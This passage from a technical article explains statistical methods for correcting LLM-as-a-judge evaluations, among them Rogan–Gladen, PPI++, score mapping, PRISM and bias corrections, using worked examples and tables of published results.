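Suppose people would pass 600 of 900 answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge passes 540 of those 600 answers and 90 of the other 300. Its pass rate is therefore 630 out of 900, or 70 per cent, when the true rate is 66.7 per cent.

The errors cancel only if the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. For this judge, that happens when exactly 75 per cent of the answers are good:

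| True share | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |

The judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so their scores end up closer together than they should be. Judging more answers makes the pass rate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even a judge that agrees with the true labels 85 per cent of the time can still give a pass rate up to 15 points too high or too low. If it overrates the weaker of two models and underrates the stronger, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart.

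They also show how a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge itself answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and five more right, and model B gets those 80 and ten more right. The judge passes any answer that matches its own. It therefore passes 95 of A's answers, the 80 they both got right and the 15 they both got wrong, but only 90 of B's, because it marks B's ten extra correct answers as wrong.

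### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It comes from collecting the terms in $\theta$ in the formula above,

$$p = \theta\,(q_0 + q_1 - 1) + (1 - q_0)$$

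and solving for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $p = 0.70$, $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.70$, this gives 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667, the true share.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.60 in this example. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If two models' true pass rates differ by ten points and the judge has the same error rates for both, their measured pass rates differ by six. The correction restores the ten-point difference, but it also magnifies any error in the inputs by the same factor.

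The evaluator estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the human-labelled calibration set, so the result inherits any problem with the choice of raters.

### When the judge's error rates change

Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60 after an update and nobody notices. The model under test has not changed. The judge now passes 120 of the 300 bad answers instead of 90, so its pass rate rises from 0.700 to 0.733. The evaluator still uses the old error rates and gets (0.733 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.722, so the model seems to have improved by 5.6 points.

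The same fall does far more damage if the judge was weak to begin with. The second column of figures shows a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both start at 0.60:

| | $q_1$ = 0.90, $q_0$ = 0.70 | $q_1$ = 0.60, $q_0$ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J before the change | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Pass rate before the change | 0.700 | 0.533 |
| Pass rate after specificity falls by 0.10 | 0.733 | 0.567 |
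| Result of the old correction | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| True share | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In both cases the pass rate rises by 3.3 points. Dividing by a J of 0.20 instead of 0.60 turns that into an error of almost 17 points. In general, if sensitivity changes by $\Delta q_1$ and specificity by $\Delta q_0$ after the calibration, the error is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

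where $J$ is the value from the old calibration. Rescoring a set of anchors would reveal the change.

### Prediction-powered inference

The other standard method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. People label a random sample of $m$ answers, and the judge scores those as well as $n$ further answers. The evaluator then calculates

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}})$$

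Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the sample that people passed, $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same sample that the judge passed, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the further answers that the judge passed.

Suppose people pass 63 per cent of the sample, while the judge passes 67 per cent of it and 70 per cent of the further answers. The sample was apparently worse than the rest, by chance, so the estimate should be above 63 per cent. Setting $\lambda = 1$ adds the full three-point difference between the judge's pass rates, giving 66 per cent, while $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge's ratings and leaves the estimate at 63 per cent.

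Plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) always sets $\lambda$ to 1. If the judge is poor, this adds noise and can give a worse estimate than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by choosing the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise. For pass-or-fail verdicts the best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)}$$

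which the evaluator estimates from the labelled data. It shrinks to zero along with J, so a useless judge drops out of the calculation. The Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by J instead and become wildly unstable.

PPI++ also works for scores on a scale, with average marks in place of pass rates. If a judge always marks 150 points too low, the error is the same in $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$, so it cancels. Sunkavalli in effect used this formula with $\lambda = 1$ when he corrected a judge's average on school essays with human-marked anchors.

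### Where the uncertainty comes from

A Rogan–Gladen estimate has three sources of sampling error: the judge's pass rate on $n$ answers, its specificity on the $m_0$ bad answers that people labelled, and its sensitivity on the $m_1$ good ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

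More calls to the judge shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels, and J magnifies all three.

For PPI++, the uncertainty is that of the human labels alone, reduced according to how closely the judge's verdicts follow them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variance formulas for several such methods. With the best $\lambda$, the one for PPI++ comes to

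$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}}) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

The table applies these formulas to the judge from the first example, with 200 human labels and 2,000 more answers that only the judge has scored.

| Method | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.5 points |
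| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.0 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points |

The evaluator who uses Rogan–Gladen here would do better to ignore the judge. The method uses the 200 labels only to learn the judge's error rates, although the labels themselves already show roughly what share of the answers is good. PPI++ uses both kinds of information, and Chen and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail labels no standard method has a smaller variance in large samples. (The uncorrected pass rate has a margin of only ±2.0 points, but around a value that is 3.3 points too high.)

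Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used three sets of 414 to 494 votes between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, a tenth of the votes served as the human labels. The 90 per cent intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless for telling which model had won. The uncorrected intervals were the least reliable, and for some pairs they never contained the true win rate.

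The judges may not have helped PPI++ much either. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval no wider than about 26 points. The judges' J values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, too low for their verdicts to narrow that interval much.

Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85 per cent on each for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judge calls and a model that gets half its answers right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

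They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than ten points, but it is a favourable case. The judge has the same error rates as in the first example and passes 30 per cent of the answers, as it would if every answer were bad. The corrected share of good answers is therefore about zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a share can't be negative. With a pass rate of 70 per cent, the same precision requires roughly 540 labels.

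One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled sample need not match the test's mix of good and bad answers. Suppose an evaluator deliberately labels 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge passes 60 per cent while people pass 50 per cent. Plain PPI subtracts the ten-point difference from the judge's 70 per cent pass rate on the test and gets 60 per cent, well below the true 66.7. Rogan–Gladen still gets 66.7, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in any mix of good and bad answers. An anchor set that deliberately includes many flawed items therefore suits Rogan–Gladen but not PPI++.

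### One calibration for several models

Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every model's scores. This could greatly reduce human labelling, but Fiedler found that it can produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

Fiedler compared two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key, so he could check every estimate. For the shared calibration, he measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

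The gaps in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared calibration, but divided them between the two models.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen's answers | True gap | Raw gap | Rogan–Gladen, shared | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
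| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points. With a shared calibration and Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points worse (95 per cent interval −49 to −19).

Mistral Large, as the judge, marked 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. It passed 69.9 per cent of Gemma's answers overall. Correcting that pass rate with the judge's error rates on Qwen gave an estimate of 24 per cent, when 76.6 per cent of Gemma's answers were actually correct.

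The raw scores already had the wrong sign. When two models share a calibration, the correction for the gap between them reduces to

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{J}$$

so it multiplies the raw gap by a constant greater than 1. As long as the judge is better than chance, this can never turn a wrong sign into a right one. In biology it made a misleading result look much stronger.

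Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left Rogan–Gladen intervals about 100 points wide. In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size by about nine points. PPI++ is unbiased when its labelled sample is random, so the most likely cause of the error is an unlucky split of the questions into calibration and test sets. Fiedler made that split only once, and both judges' results depend on it.

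These judges had a hard task because they could not see the final answer, and a model can reach the right option by poor reasoning. Their low J values may not be typical of judges that can see the answer. But the maths results show that a shared calibration can mislead even when the judges are reasonably good. The two models were nearly tied, and the difference in J between them could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero.

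Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes such results should:

- say whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method
- report the size of the calibration set and whether several models share it
- give confidence intervals and explain which kinds of randomness they cover
- report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals
- when comparing models, also report the difference in J between them, with its interval
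- weaken the conclusion if J is low or differs clearly between models.

The evaluator computes the confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result thousands of times on random redraws of the data. The evaluator redraws the calibration and test sets separately and keeps both models' answers to each question together, so the comparison stays paired.

An evaluator must label some answers from every model to calculate the difference in J, so sharing a calibration saves less labelling. Fiedler sets no minimum acceptable value for J. He treats the figures as warning signs, and the maths example shows why a good result isn't enough to show that a shared calibration is reliable.

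### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half the labels

Even at its best, PPI++ can reduce the number of human labels needed by only a limited amount. Dorner and colleagues measure the gain by the factor $\tau$, the variance of the estimate from human labels alone divided by the variance when the judge is also used. If $\tau$ is 1.5, 200 labels and a judge give an estimate as precise as 300 labels without one.

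Their limit has two parts. The first applies to any judge and says that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ with the best $\lambda$, so that

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many answers the judge scores. The second concerns $\rho$. Let $A$ be the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the true label:

$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le \theta, \text{ then } \rho^2 \le 0.5 \text{ and therefore } \tau \le 2$$

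The result depends on these assumptions:

- The true labels and the verdicts are both pass or fail.
- The labelled answers are a random sample, which the evaluator doesn't choose in the light of earlier results, and the answers that only the judge scores are a separate random sample.
- The method is unbiased and works only with labels and verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the question.
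- The judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50 per cent and no higher than the model's own score.

The last assumption means that the judge is no better than the model under test. In a yes/no task, the judge's agreement rate is its own accuracy on the questions. Dorner and colleagues have in mind a newly released model that is stronger than the models available to judge it, on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

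The reason for the limit is that a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge no better than the model makes at least as many of its own. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdict is correct on 950 of them too. The judge's 50 errors can fall in different places:

| The judge's 50 errors | $\rho^2$ | Largest possible $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| It catches all 50 bad answers but also fails 50 good ones | 0.47 | 1.9 |
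| It misses 25 bad answers and fails 25 good ones | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| It passes everything | 0 | 1.0 |

In the first row, half of the answers the judge marks as failing are good, so a human still has to find out which. In the last row, the judge agrees with people 95 per cent of the time, but using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

The condition is sufficient for the limit but not necessary. In the first example, the judge agrees with people on 83 per cent of answers and the model gets 67 per cent right, so the condition fails, but the largest possible $\tau$ is still only 1.6. In pairwise comparisons between equally good models, each model wins half the time, so almost any useful judge fails to meet the condition. If such a judge agrees with people 85 per cent of the time and errs equally in both directions, $\tau$ is still at most 1.96.

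Dorner and colleagues found much the same in data from 2024. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the largest possible gain was below two for all six models. On the exam questions of MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts always raised the gain, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for PPI++, under a similar condition.

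These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. A judge can exceed this limit only if it is better than the model it is judging. The limit then rises in proportion, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model under test could at most quadruple the value of the labels. An evaluator may have a better judge when using a leading model to test a small, cheap one, or when the judge has an answer key or other help that makes checking easier than answering.

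### Ways around the limit

Later work gives up one or another of the theorem's assumptions, with moderate gains so far.

One way to prevent a small labelled sample from producing an absurd correction is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a plausible range. If people found 20 failures in the labelled sample and the judge caught 15 of them, the method allows the judge's true catch rate to be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.83. The bias appears when the true rate is outside that range.

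The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with similar methods. A version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30 per cent cut has the same effect as adding roughly 40 per cent more labels. These are the best results, mostly from tests with few labels, and people still have to label answers from the model under test.

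An evaluator can also choose which answers people label instead of drawing them at random. Dorner and colleagues tried dividing the questions into groups before applying PPI, but for the strongest models, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) covers more elaborate ways of choosing. It notes that one of them, AcTracer, relies on a model's hidden states (its activations), which closed interfaces don't provide.

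In a continuing ranking of many models, an evaluator can use the votes so far to choose which models people compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that adding a judge can reduce how often people need to see each model to reach a given precision. The human share of comparisons could fall towards zero only if the judge were perfect, so in practice people have to keep voting.

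### What a new judge or a new model costs in labels

Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ use only the judge's verdicts and human labels. An outsider using a closed judge must supply the labels, but with the same data gets exactly the same corrected average as the company that owns the judge.

A new version of the judge doesn't require new human labels if the evaluator kept the labelled answers and can have the new version score them.

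PPI++ requires people to label a sample of each new model's own answers. Rogan–Gladen can work without these new labels if the judge's error rates are the same for the new model as for the old ones. In biology, the error rates of Fiedler's judges differed between models, which could only be detected with labels for both.

An evaluator who compares five models with 200 labels each needs 1,000 human labels, whose price depends on who does the rating. If the judge changes, the evaluator repeats 1,000 judge calls for the calibration and rescores the test answers, but doesn't pay for new labels. Adding a sixth model requires 200 more labels. Updating any of the first five also requires 200, because the old labels describe answers that the model no longer gives. If the updated model is closed, its developer may not announce the change.

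## Correcting individual scores using only the judge's answers

A judge's average score can be right even when every individual score is wrong. Suppose a judge scores long essays 100 points too high and short essays 100 points too low, and half the essays are long. The errors cancel in the average, but a pupil who wrote a good short essay can still fail because of them. Individual scores also matter to anyone who uses a judge to pick the better of two answers or to train another model. A developer who used this judge's scores to reward a chatbot would train it to write longer answers.

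Subtracting the judge's average error, as Sunkavalli did with his anchor essays, moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't solve this problem. The evaluator needs a rule that corrects some items more than others. The simplest rules use only the judge's score. Others use the text of the answers or how the score changes when the instructions change.

### Mapping judge scores to human scores

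Let $j$ be the judge's score for an item, $h$ the human score and $g(j)$ the corrected score. The evaluator fits $g$ on items that have both scores and then applies it to new ones. A straight-line map has two numbers to fit:

$$g(j) = \alpha + \beta j$$

Isotonic regression allows any shape that never goes down, and picks the one with the smallest squared error:

$$g = \arg\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \bigl(h_i - g(j_i)\bigr)^2$$

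To compute it, the evaluator lines up the items by judge score and averages neighbouring human scores wherever they fall instead of rising.

Quantile matching ignores which human score belongs to which item and compares only the two distributions. If 30 per cent of the judge's scores are 6 or lower, a 6 becomes the score that 30 per cent of the human scores don't exceed:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr)$$

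Here $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's scores at or below $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ turns a share back into a human score.

The table applies all three to five answers marked out of 10:

| Answer | Human | Judge | Straight line | Isotonic | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8 |
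| Average error | | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every map lowers the judge's average score from 7 to 5, the human average, and makes the typical error much smaller. But people scored B above C, the judge scored C above B, and no map restores the human order. Isotonic regression gives B and C the same score. Quantile matching produces the same five scores that people gave, but swaps the scores of B and C. With a pass mark of 5, it therefore fails B and passes C, while the human scores pass B and fail C.

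This holds for any non-decreasing map, however many labels the evaluator collects. The map's only input is the judge's score, so it gives the same output for a 7 that should have been a 4 as for a 7 that should have been a 6.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections on five datasets with scores from 1 to 5. It used GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller open-weight models as judges, and kept 30 per cent of the items for testing. The table gives median results. The distribution gap is the average distance the judge's scores would have to move for their distribution to match the human one.

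| | Average error | Distribution gap | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

The first row follows from the reported percentage improvements. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

The three maps have nearly the same average error, so the choice between them depends on what the scores are for. If a judge's scores track human ratings only weakly, the safest guess for any single answer is close to the average, so the two regressions assign few very high or very low scores. Quantile matching assigns as many top scores as people do, though not necessarily to the same answers, so it suits an evaluator who wants the right share of answers above a pass mark.

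Subasic and colleagues propose quantile matching, and their comparison may favor it. They updated quantile matching and the straight-line fit after every new label, and their charts show these methods at the point where they did best on the test items, which an evaluator could not pick in advance. They fitted isotonic regression only once, so it did not get the same advantage.

These maps need few labels. Stopping after 200 labels typically left the error 5 to 6 per cent above the lowest error in the run, and stopping after 100 left it about 9 per cent above. Both rules beat five more elaborate methods of deciding when to stop. More labels did not help on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own marking criteria and every correction did poorly. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate map for each task or criterion.

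### PRISM: asking again with a different emphasis

To put B back ahead of C, the evaluator needs to know something about the two answers besides their scores. An evaluator with an open-weight judge could look at its activations. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, get extra information from a closed judge by asking it to score the same item again under slightly different instructions:

1. Score the item with the ordinary prompt. Call the result $s^0$.
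2. Pick an attribute, such as how much of an article's important content a summary covers. Ask for the score again, with an instruction to give that attribute more weight than usual. Then ask with an instruction to give it less. Call these scores $s^+$ and $s^-$.
3. Take the differences $\Delta^+ = s^+ - s^0$ and $\Delta^- = s^0 - s^-$.
4. Repeat this for the other attributes.
5. On items with human scores, find the combination of differences that best predicts how far the judge is from people.
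6. For a new item, predict that error from its differences and subtract it from $s^0$.

One recorded example uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The article reports that Barcelona's president has no plans to replace the club's manager, and the summary is one short sentence saying so. Sol gave it 6 out of 10. The score fell to 5 with more weight on coverage and rose to 7 with less. Both differences (5 − 6 and 6 − 7) are therefore −1, as one would expect for a summary that leaves out nearly everything.

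For step 5 they use ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\lambda \sum_k \beta_k^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(s^0_i - y_i - \sum_k \beta_k \Delta_{ik}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the human score of item $i$, and $k$ runs over all the differences, two per attribute. The first term penalises large coefficients. Many of the differences overlap, so without this penalty the regression could fit chance patterns in the labelled items. The evaluator sets the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by testing several values on labelled items left out of the fit.

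Suppose both coverage coefficients are 0.5, meaning the judge gives coverage more weight than people do. The Barcelona summary's score becomes 6 − (0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 7. If the score of answer B in the earlier table responds the same way to changes in the weight on coverage, it also rises from 6 to 7. If answer C gains a point from more weight on coverage and loses one from less, its score drops from 7 to 6, which correctly places B above C.

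### PRISM against rubrics

Yamamoto and Kuroki tested the method mainly on the SummEval summaries and on HANNA, a set of 96 writing prompts with 11 stories each. The judges were Sol, with its reasoning switched off, and Jev, the hosted model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each figure is a rank correlation with human scores, calculated separately among the summaries of each article or the stories for each prompt, then averaged over the articles or prompts.

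| | SummEval, Jev | SummEval, Sol | HANNA, Jev | HANNA, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.459 | 0.462 |
| PRISM | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.546 |
| PRISM, original score reweighted | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.603 | 0.557 |
| SAJA, broad rubric | 0.703 | 0.659 | 0.524 | 0.443 |
| SAJA, detailed rubric | **0.745** | 0.707 | 0.549 | 0.528 |
| G-Eval | 0.701 | **0.721** | 0.528 | **0.587** |

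The second version of PRISM also fits a weight for $s^0$, which the first leaves at 1. Both versions beat the uncorrected judge in every column by more than chance would explain, but a rubric method did best in three of the four columns. SAJA has the judge rate each item on a list of criteria, then combines the ratings with a statistical model trained on human labels. G-Eval here simply averages the ratings across criteria and uses no human labels.

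With Sol, an evaluator could have used G-Eval to get better rankings on both datasets without collecting any labels. But G-Eval computed nearly all of Sol's ratings from token probabilities, which many services withhold, whereas PRISM required only the scores that Sol printed.

PRISM also takes many more calls than an uncorrected judge. Sol scored the 16 summaries of a SummEval article together, so the uncorrected scores took one call per article. PRISM made 38. Eight attributes, each with more and with less weight and in two wordings, account for 32 of them, and one is the original. The other five added a neutral sentence, such as an instruction to take its time, and served only as controls. On HANNA, Sol scored one story per call and PRISM needed 41 calls for each story, or 43,296 for the whole set instead of 1,056. G-Eval did better there with six ratings per story. (Jev answers all the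 questions about an item in one call, so the number of calls doesn't rise.)

An evaluator can reduce this cost by using fewer attributes. A typical set of four of the eight gave Sol 0.011 of its 0.013 gain on SummEval, and Jev 0.043 of its 0.05. The choice of attributes hardly mattered. For Jev, eight style attributes, such as length and the use of lists, worked as well as eight taken from a quality rubric.

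PRISM can be useless when the judge scores on a coarse scale. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the HANNA stories from 1 to 10, four in five of the differences were zero, and PRISM lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.445 to 0.430. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM raised the correlation from 0.432 to 0.483.

On four other benchmarks, covering dialogue, helpfulness, chat preferences and correctness, PRISM raised Jev's accuracy in choosing the better answer by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and none of these gains was clearly different from zero. Yamamoto and Kuroki had used SummEval while developing the method, so the results on that benchmark may be somewhat inflated.

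The number of human labels required is another obstacle. Each SummEval correction used expert scores for 1,280 summaries, and each HANNA correction used human scores for about 840 stories. The correction improves the ranking but does not put the scores on the human scale, because the regression compares summaries only with others of the same article. An evaluator who wants to apply a pass mark would still have to convert the scores with one of the simpler maps.

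### Using a correction on another task

All these labels would be easier to justify if a correction fitted on one task also worked on others. Yamamoto and Kuroki leave open whether PRISM's corrections do. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an audit from September 2026, tested whether simpler maps do.

The audit covers eight domains, including school maths, general knowledge, summaries and computer code, with 40 questions in each. Small models wrote the answers, and thirteen judges gave the probability that each answer was correct. The labels came from answer keys, unit tests and similar rules, not from human raters. For each judge and each ordered pair of domains, the researchers fitted a correction on the first domain and tested it on the second. They ran 1,176 of these transfers, including a repeat on answers from another model.

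The Brier score measures the result. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main experiment has 448 transfers with eight small open-weight judges. Temperature scaling fits one number, and Platt scaling also fits a constant.

| Correction | Source of the labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
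|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | The seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred best, probably because it fits only one parameter. Platt scaling also fits a constant, which reflects how often answers were right in the old domain and may be quite wrong for the new one.

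The judges performed very poorly before these improvements. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering "50 per cent" every time. Temperature scaling lowered the average to 0.267 with labels from one other domain and to 0.243 with 16 labels from the new domain. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making very overconfident judges less confident in all their answers.

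A correction fitted on another domain can do more harm to a better judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and Platt scaling fitted on another domain made it worse by 0.052 on average. When fitted on 16 answers from the new domain, the same method improved it by 0.052 and didn't make it worse in any transfer. Sonnet was the only leading model in the audit, but four open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

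A correction can fail completely in a new domain even when answers are right as often there as in the old one, so an evaluator can't decide whether to reuse it by comparing accuracy alone. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25 per cent probability of being right and the rest 75 per cent, and both figures are accurate in the old domain. In the new domain, the answers rated at 25 per cent are right three quarters of the time, and the others one quarter. Half the answers are right in each domain, but every stated probability in the new one is off by 50 percentage points.

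The accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm done by Platt scaling, with a confidence interval that included zero, and a correlation of 0.09 on the second model's answers. The researchers also derived a formal test that uses the gap and the change in the judge's average score to prove that a correction must fail. In simulations the test produced no false alarms, but it detected no bad transfers with 256 labels from each domain and only 13 per cent of them with 1,024. It can't show that a transfer is safe. Sixteen labels help far more when the evaluator uses them to fit a new correction.

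A correction that improves the probabilities can still make decisions worse. In one test, the evaluator accepted any answer with a probability of at least 50 per cent and received a fixed penalty for declining to decide on the others. Platt scaling, fitted on the other domains, pushed many scores below 50 per cent. The share of answers accepted fell from 74 to 37 per cent, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A pass mark chosen for the old scores needs rechecking after any correction.

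### Correcting for position, length and model family

A single map also fails when a judge's errors depend on something other than its score. Suppose a judge puts the chance that the first answer is better at 50 per cent in every comparison, and people choose the first answer half the time. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but if people choose the first answer 70 per cent of the time when it is longer and 30 per cent when it is shorter, the judge is off by 20 points in both groups. No map can correct the two groups differently, because all the scores are the same.

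*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CallM, a correction for such cases. The judge states once how confident it is that the first answer is better. An open-weight model (in the main tests, the same model as the judge) converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and style. A learning algorithm then searches the labelled comparisons for groups in which the stated confidence is too high or too low, and adjusts it there. The evaluator doesn't have to name the groups in advance, though naming them helps.

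The tests used five datasets and covered three biases: towards answers in a particular position, towards longer answers and towards the judge's own model family. In all 14 combinations of bias and dataset that the data allowed, CallM left smaller errors within the groups than single maps fitted to the same labels. On average, its accuracy in predicting the human choice was 4.6 percentage points higher than the uncorrected judge's.

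How well the method works depends heavily on the number of labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 59,000 labelled comparisons for fitting, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent, and the error measure for position groups fell to 2.8, compared with 7.7 for the next best method. On MT-bench, with about 570 labelled comparisons, the same error measure was still 13.4, and accuracy was no better than the best rival method's. Both judges tested were open-weight. The method would also work with a closed judge, because it requires only the judge's stated confidence, but the evaluator would then have to run a separate open-weight model to convert the answers.

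Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, need far fewer human labels because they estimate less. DIAL gives a score to each model under test, not to each answer, so it can correct a leaderboard but not an essay mark. For a judge with position effect $b$, the probability of preferring model 1 to model 2 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2 + ab)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the judge's underlying scores for the models, and $a$ is 1 if model 1's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. With a score difference of 0.5 and a position effect of 1, the judge prefers model 1 in 82 per cent of comparisons when its answer comes first and in 38 per cent when it comes second. Fitting the formula to comparisons in both orders separates the two effects and gives a preference of 62 per cent with position removed.

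DIAL does this for many judges at once. It finds the scores they have in common and uses human votes to adjust those scores. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair of answers presented in both orders. On Chatbot Arena votes about 20 models, a ranking from human votes alone needed 800 votes before the calculation worked in every random split of the data. DIAL's rankings already agreed well with held-out human votes when it used fewer than 800.

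Part of the saving comes from trusting the judges. In the simplest version of DIAL, the judges set the order of the models unless the human votes reverse it completely, and the votes set only how far apart the scores are. If all the judges share a preference that people don't have, this version keeps it. The adaptive version also lets the human votes change the shared scores. When Cai and colleagues cut the judges' verdicts to 2,000, the adaptive version's rankings improved as they added human votes, while the simple version's hardly changed.

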